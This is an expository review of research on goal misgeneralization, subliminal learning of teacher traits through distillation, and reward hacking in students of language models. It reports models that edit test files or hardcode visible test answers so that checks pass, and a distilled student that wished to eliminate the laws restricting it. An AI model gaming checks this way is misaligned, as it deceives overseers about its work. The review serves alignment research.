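*Goal Misgeneralization*, a paper co-written by Rohin Shah, describes an agent that learned to imitate because imitation earned it rewards. The agent was rewarded for visiting colored spheres in the right order, and in training a partner often demonstrated that order. When the experimenters substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations showed that it was losing points.

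When the experimenters instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Both changes made the agent fail, but it lost many points by competently following the wrong partner and would usually lose none by getting stuck.

*Goal Misgeneralization* also includes a case without reinforcement learning. The language model Gopher was given ten example dialogues in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, with no unknowns, it first asked "What's 6?" The paper interprets this as a goal of asking the user at least one question before answering, though a habit of opening with a question would produce the same behavior.

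These experiments show that agents can learn the wrong goal, but not how an agent's training determines which goal it learns. Brown and Young studied this more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes. Twelve agents had one target, and the others had two targets in sequence. They then tested every agent in 276 environments, each offering a different pair of objects.

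The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, rather than erratic or based simply on which object looked most like their latest target. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, they could use these scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often.

Shape usually mattered more than color. Agents still valued features of their first target after training on the second. When the two targets shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the second target's other feature less than they otherwise would have. An agent's goal in a new maze therefore depended on its whole training history. But Brown and Young used the same network design and learning algorithm for all the agents and trained each only once, so other systems might have different preferences.

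### Cloned and reward-trained agents under the same changes

Few studies train the same network by both behavioral cloning and reinforcement learning and compare the results. Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, did so with agents that had to walk to a given point in a simulated building. The clone learned from shortest paths that a planning program had calculated, while the other agent learned from its own attempts.

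The clone succeeded on about 96% of the routes it had trained on but did worse on new combinations of start and destination in the same buildings. The reward-trained agent succeeded on 96.75% of these new routes and also beat the clone in unfamiliar buildings. Doubling the number of recorded routes almost closed the gap on a measure that gives less credit for longer paths. The clone still reached its destination less often, but it took the shortest path whenever it arrived.

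Song suspects that the reward-trained agent could combine parts of earlier journeys, including failed ones, while the clone had learned only what shortest paths look like. But the reward-trained agent also had more help, because part of its reward measured progress toward the destination after every step. When Song removed that part, the agent failed completely.

Both agents always received the distance and direction to their destination, so neither had to choose between an old goal and a new one. The reward-trained agent was better at reaching new destinations, but the experiment does not show that it was more inclined to seek them.

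*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar weakness in clones that receive a goal as input. Suppose one recording goes from the kitchen through the hall to the bedroom, and another from the bathroom through the hall to the garden. A planner could combine them to get from the kitchen to the garden, but an ordinary clone often fails because no single recording shows the whole route.

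Lawson and colleagues also trained the student to predict its own internal representation of later situations. This encourages it to represent the garden and the hall similarly, so that a student heading for the garden first goes to the hall. Their method did better on average than the alternatives they tested. So part of the clone's difficulty came from how it represented places, and a student trained on the same kind of recordings could pursue new goals better.

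*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) compared further training on demonstrations with reinforcement learning in robots. The task was to pick up an object and put it in a container, and the model was OpenVLA, which turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Reinforcement learning did much better on tests of execution, which included moving the object partway through the task. It did moderately better with unfamiliar objects and instructions, and about equally well when only the scene's appearance changed. The model trained with reinforcement learning had also started from 140 demonstrations, so the study compared cloning alone with cloning followed by reinforcement learning.

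### Robots whose target has moved

Very few experiments move a cloned student's goal and record where the student then goes. Nobody seems to have published the most direct counterpart to the CoinRun experiment, which would be to clone a coin-seeking planner on levels where the coin is always at the end, then test the clone with the coin moved. The nearest evidence comes from robot models that were pretrained on images and text, then trained on demonstrations to control a simulated arm.

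In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered a popular set of robot tasks on which these models succeed more than 90% of the time. When they moved the target object, the arm tended to reach for its old position. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still tried to grasp it, and when they put alphabet soup in its place, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with gibberish hardly changed the arm's movements.

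*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that models asked for a different object in the same scene nearly always performed the original action on the original object. *FocusVLA* (2026) describes a model that dropped an object and still made the motion of placing it at its destination. We would expect this from a student that repeats actions regardless of their results.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* and found that the cause is not always the same. They began by swapping the requested object with another and recording where the gripper first closed. Five models almost always went to the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

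They then kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. Three models still went to where the scene's usual target stood, regardless of the new instruction. The other three, including π0.5, mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in the training scenes for that object. The instruction did change where these models went, but it led them to a memorized location instead of to the object.

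π0.5 could often locate the object that it failed to reach for. Its internal processing of the object's name focused on the object's new position in the image. The instruction could affect the arm's movements either through the image, by picking out the named object, or directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately, using a stricter count under which the unmodified model had reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

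The model therefore had both a tendency to seek the object and a habit of returning to where the object used to be, and it usually followed the habit. The chess network that found a winning move and then played a safer one had a similar conflict. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct route, without retraining π0.5. On one group of tasks, this raised the share of moved objects that the model reached from 22.0% to 52.6%. It did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name the model had not reliably connected with the right bottle.

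The distance the object has moved also matters. In scenes where the object's old place was empty, π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 centimeters, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 centimeters, and 24% of those that had moved farther. If Zhang and colleagues had tested only small moves, π0.5 would have seemed to seek the object reliably.

In the demonstrations, reaching for the object and reaching for its usual place produced the same movement, so training did little to favor the object over the place. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, so the habit barely helped there and did no harm. The student that learned to experiment from recordings had much more informative data, in which the goal and the way to achieve it kept changing.

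## Whether a language model's dispositions pass to its students

Anyone who looked at the robots' recordings could have seen that the objects never moved. Language models can be harder to check because a student can pick up a trait that nobody can find in its training data.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a copy of the original model on those lists, the copy came to prefer owls too. The same thing happened with computer code and written reasoning. Students of a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gives harmful or deceptive answers, became misaligned themselves.

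### Owls in lists of numbers

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, followed this procedure with two small open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B:

1. They gave a model a bias toward one animal, for example through a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation).
2. They asked it to continue short sequences of integers, and kept 30,000 answers that contained nothing but positive integers below 1,000.
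3. They trained an unbiased copy of the original model to predict these answers.
4. They asked the copy about its favorite animal and counted how often it named the teacher's.

The third step is ordinary behavioral cloning, in which each action is the next piece of a list. After it, the students reliably named the teacher's animal more often, and Llama students of prompted teachers named it almost every time.

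Hadley and Gultepe concluded that a teacher's bias probably affects the numbers it writes through accidental connections in the network, not through meaningful associations. An example of a meaningful association would be a model that loves cats writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should have weakened meaningful associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. A student that shares the teacher's accidental connections can pick up the bias from the numbers, while a different model usually can't. Even shuffling the numbers within each list destroys the effect.

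Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the bias can be very simple. A prompt to love cats shifted the teacher's activations by a roughly constant pattern, called a steering vector, and the student learned a similar one. When the researchers removed this pattern from the teacher as it wrote, but left the prompt in place, almost nothing passed to the student. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference. Preferences for four animals never transferred to one of the models, and adding the pattern for any of those animals directly to that model had no effect on its stated favorite.

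The single-pattern account may not hold for every model, since Hadley and Gultepe found no such pattern in the students of their prompted teachers. Blank and colleagues also saw preferences transfer when they trained a small set of added weights, a common way to adapt a model with little compute, but not when they retrained the whole network.

### Why copying unrelated outputs moves the student toward the teacher

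Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version of it. The teacher and student start with the same weights, and Δ is the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. J is a matrix that contains the rate at which each copied output changes with each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step toward the teacher's outputs then changes the student's weights by

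δ = ε JᵀJΔ,

where ε is the size of the step. We can check whether this goes in the teacher's direction by taking the dot product of the two changes:

Δ · δ = ε ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher. It moves the student closer whenever the teacher's change affects the copied outputs at all.

Suppose the teacher's change Δ was one small gradient step on some loss, such as a penalty for failing to praise owls. Then Δ = −ηg, where g is the gradient of that loss and η is the step size. The student's step δ changes the same loss by about g · δ = −(ε/η)‖JΔ‖², which is zero or negative. The student therefore gets better at the teacher's task, or at least no worse, without seeing an example of it.

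A model with only two weights, a and b, shows why it matters that the teacher and student start with the same weights. The model's preference for owls depends only on a and rises with it, while the numbers it writes depend on a + b. Both weights start at 1, and training raises the teacher's a to 1.2, so its sum becomes 2.2. A student that starts with the same weights and copies only the sum raises both weights equally, to 1.1. It now matches the teacher's numbers and has gained half as much preference for owls as the teacher did. Another student starts with a = 0.8 and b = 1.7, so it has to lower each weight by 0.15 to reach 2.2, and its preference for owls weakens. If the numbers depended only on b, the first student would already match the teacher, and its preference would not change.

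Zhang and Chen stress that the theorem applies only near the starting point. After the first step the rates in J change, and nothing guarantees that later steps still point toward the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to recognize digits, while the student, which began with the same weights, learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise.

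The student then recognized real digits with an average accuracy of 55% over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its training steps were almost unrelated to learning digits, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction), but about 78% of them had a small component that improved digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs just as well.

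In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive two further predictions from the same mathematics, and their experiments supported both. The first is that more spare outputs transfer more of the teacher's skill, because each gives the student more information about how the shared layers have changed. The second is that random noise works better than real images, because it exercises more of the network.

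A student that shares its teacher's starting weights does not always acquire much of the teacher's disposition. Zhang and Chen taught teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had students with the same starting weights copy only the teachers' answers about digits. A small ordinary network made the confusion at 41% of its teacher's rate and a simulated quantum network at 95% of its teacher's rate, while convolutional networks (a standard design for images) hardly acquired it at all. How much of the confusion transferred depended on how much of the teacher's change showed up in its answers about digits.

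### Whether an inherited preference is a goal

The theorem covers anything that depends on the weights, including a skill, a tone of voice or a favorite animal. It is not specific to goals, since it also holds for a digit classifier. If training had given the teacher a goal, a student with the same starting weights could move toward having that goal in the same way, whether or not the recorded actions served it.

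But a student can name owls as its favorite animal without having a goal concerning owls. A student with such a goal would, for example, switch charities if the one it supported stopped protecting owls. The animal experiments measured only answers to questions about preferences, so they can't distinguish a student that cares about owls from one with a habit of mentioning them. The steering-vector result makes a habit the more natural explanation, because adding one constant pattern to a network is enough to make it talk about cats.

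Cloud and colleagues showed the number lists to language models, which could not work out which animal the writer loved. The simulator view holds that the student should treat the lists as evidence about the kind of character who would write them, so it explains the student's preference poorly. The student did not need to recognize an owl lover in the numbers, because the training step changed weights that both the numbers and the preference depend on. A defender of the simulator view could still say that the changed weights now favor an owl-loving persona, but this describes the outcome without explaining why numbers would produce it.

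The results fit better with the view that students learn correlates, although the number lists and the preference for owls are connected only inside the network, whereas the brake light accompanied the driver's braking in the recorded world. The results also complicate the argument that predicting a planner requires planning. That argument assumes that training favors the shortest rule that fits the data, but the student acquired a preference for owls even though a rule about numbers alone would have fitted the lists.

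### More data and different models

More data can make an inherited trait more specific. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested students trained on number lists from teachers that each favored one of 16 animals. Compared with students of an unbiased teacher, students trained on 1,000 lists showed the largest increase in preference for their teacher's animal in only two of the 16 cases. With 40,000 lists, they did so in 14. Students trained on little data often acquired a related preference, such as one for lions when the teacher favored tigers. Repeating the same few lists many times did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

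The same method transmitted more than animal preferences. Dong and colleagues gave a teacher a system prompt that made it evil, then trained students only on lists of numbers it generated. On 300 open questions, language-model judges rated 2.0% of a control student's answers unsafe, compared with 10.7% for a student trained on 10,000 lists and 33.7% for one trained on 40,000. Human judges gave similar figures. When asked for a wish, the student trained on 40,000 lists wrote that it wished to eliminate the laws restricting it. It still began its responses to harmful requests with a refusal about as often as before, so it had not simply lost its safety training. The test recorded what the student wrote about itself but did not measure what it would do to achieve the goals its answers seemed to express.

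Dong and colleagues also found some transfer between different model families, which the theorem does not cover. They told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every mention of a model's name from its output. After training on 100,000 examples, a Gemma student rated GPT as its most likely identity. Animal and plant preferences transferred less strongly and less consistently between families than within one. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that hidden traits passed mainly to students that shared the teacher's pretrained base, and less when training used fewer unique examples.

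### What passes from a misaligned teacher

Number lists are meaningless data, but developers usually distill useful text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers misaligned in one narrow area by training them on harmful answers. Each area combined a subject (medicine, finance or sports) with a task (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing or summarizing). Students then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts, in one of three ways. Some copied the teacher's text, some matched the teacher's full probabilities for each token of that text, and some learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them.

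If x₁ to x_N are the tokens that the student π writes, and π_T is the teacher, the on-policy loss is

L = E[ Σ ( log π(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − log π_T(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ) ],

where the average runs over the student's own answers. A token to which the student gave a probability of 50% and the teacher 5% adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3, while one on which they agree adds nothing. Because the student learns from situations that it reaches itself, this method reduces the distribution shift that its own mistakes would otherwise cause.

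Misalignment transferred from teacher to student under all three methods. For Llama 3.1 8B, the teachers gave misaligned but coherent answers 83.3% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The table gives the students' rates.

| Training method | Learned on varied everyday prompts | Learned on math problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
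| Matching its full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Askin and colleagues filtered harmful answers out of the teacher's text, but slightly slanted advice may have survived the filter. The math results are therefore better evidence of hidden transfer, because a solution to an equation is unlikely to contain bad advice. The on-policy results are striking because those students never trained on the teacher's text. Removing the 15–20% of their answers that a filter rejected did not reduce the transfer.

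In one experiment, one model supplied the answers and another, the teacher, supplied the probabilities, to test whether the teacher or the text matters more. When a model misaligned on medical tutoring supplied both, students averaged 52.8% misaligned answers across four kinds of prompt. The average was 51.7% when the answers came from a model misaligned on sports summaries instead, but it fell to 12.8% when the answers came from the medical tutoring model and the sports summary model was the teacher. So the teacher determined where the student misbehaved, though in other tests the choice of data affected how much it misbehaved.

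The students' misalignment spread more to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject. A student of a bad medical tutor, for example, would tend to become a bad tutor in other subjects more than a bad source of medical information. If the student had acquired a goal of harming people, we might expect it to cause harm whatever the task, though it might cause less when writing a summary than when giving advice, because a summary offers fewer chances. But Askin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models directly on an artificial language, where the "misaligned" answer was a different rule for choosing which part of the input to repeat. No goal was involved there, so the pattern looks more like a general feature of how networks extend what they learn than a sign of a harmful goal.

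Given these results, the view that an imitator stays within its teacher's conduct offers little reassurance, because the students moved toward the teacher's bad conduct, including in areas where a filter had removed every visible sign of it. Good conduct can also transfer. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher, the students returned almost to the original models' level.

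On-policy distillation can also make a student behave in ways its teacher does not. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as reinforcement learning in which the teacher's log-probability for each token is the reward. In one teacher-student pair, the student's accuracy on competition math rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. In another, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% became severely repetitive. The teacher's answers hit the limit 2.1% of the time and never became severely repetitive.

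The teacher rarely wrote such text but gave it high scores when the student did. This resembles Mixtral's prediction that an established silence would continue, which a reward-seeking agent learned to exploit. The safety argument still holds for a student that matches the teacher perfectly at every step, because that student would not behave like this. During training, however, an imperfect student can find text that its teacher scores highly but would almost never write. Ignoring answers that hit the length limit reduced the problem.

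### Students of reward hackers

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded. Training a student on records of reward hacking is a good test of whether it inherits goals, because it could learn particular tricks or learn to pursue a high score by any means.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on a dataset consisting mostly of demonstrations of low-stakes reward hacking. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), these students then hacked in new ways in new environments, and some also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading. They had therefore learned something more general than the demonstrated hacks. This might be the goal of getting a high score, but a rule such as "satisfy whatever the grader checks, and ignore the rest" would also carry over to new tasks.

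Far fewer examples can be enough to start the process. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number puzzle into a programming task with two files, one for the puzzle and one for the test that checks the answer. A model can solve the puzzle, or it can edit either file so that the test passes without a solution. The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, occasionally cheated in this way when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept 15,599 of its attempts that passed the test, as a developer might, and it had cheated in about 1.2% of them.

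Students cloned from this record almost never cheated at first, as one would expect of faithful copies of such a teacher. Khalifa and colleagues then rewarded them for passing the test, and one student, Qwen2.5-7B, came to cheat in 96% of its attempts. The same model did not learn to cheat when it received the rewards without the cloning, or when the researchers removed the examples of cheating from the record before cloning. Cloning had therefore left a tendency that rarely showed until rewards amplified it. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, hardly cheated even after the rewards.

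On the original puzzles, nearly all of the student's hacks repeated a trick from the teacher's record, which was to make the test approve every answer. A smaller model that learned to cheat through rewards alone always changed the puzzle's target number instead. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the trained models sometimes used a different trick and wrote programs that just returned the answers to the tests they could see. Such programs made up 38% of the solutions from Qwen2.5-7B that passed those tests, compared with 3% before this training.

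Khalifa and colleagues take this as evidence of a general disposition to exploit rewards. The evidence is suggestive, but the models may already have learned the shortcut in their original training, and much of the increase came after reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after cloning and 17% after reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) likewise found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, hacked far more than the related DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks.

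A better test of reward-seeking is to change what the student believes the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using three students cloned from recordings of the open model gpt-oss-120b. To make the recordings, they told the model to please the grader, its users or OpenAI's leadership in situations where the three wanted different things. They kept the runs in which it did what the chosen party wanted, deleted the instruction, and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own aim.

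They then trained each student on invented articles and memos. In one version, the grader preferred a compact way of building lists in Python and users preferred ordinary loops; in the other, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it. On short programming tasks, the student that had learned to please the grader used the compact style 81 percentage points more often after training on the version in which the grader preferred it than after training on the other. The other two students also favored their own party on these tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the user-pleasing student slightly favored the grader.

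A student that only repeated known tricks could not have done this, because no demonstration showed which style to use. The actual student changed its choice when the way to please the grader changed, which is goal-directed behavior in the sense used here. A simulator playing someone eager to please the grader would make the same choices, so the test does not show whether the student is simulating such a character or has become a planner by learning to predict one. The recordings also stated the goal in words, which gave the student more help than actions alone would have, and it may have copied the practice of asking itself what the grader wants.

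Højmark and colleagues applied the same test to a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. It shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2. Running this test on a student that had only copied hacks, with no stated goal and no rewards of its own, would show much more directly whether learning the hacks had also given it the goal.
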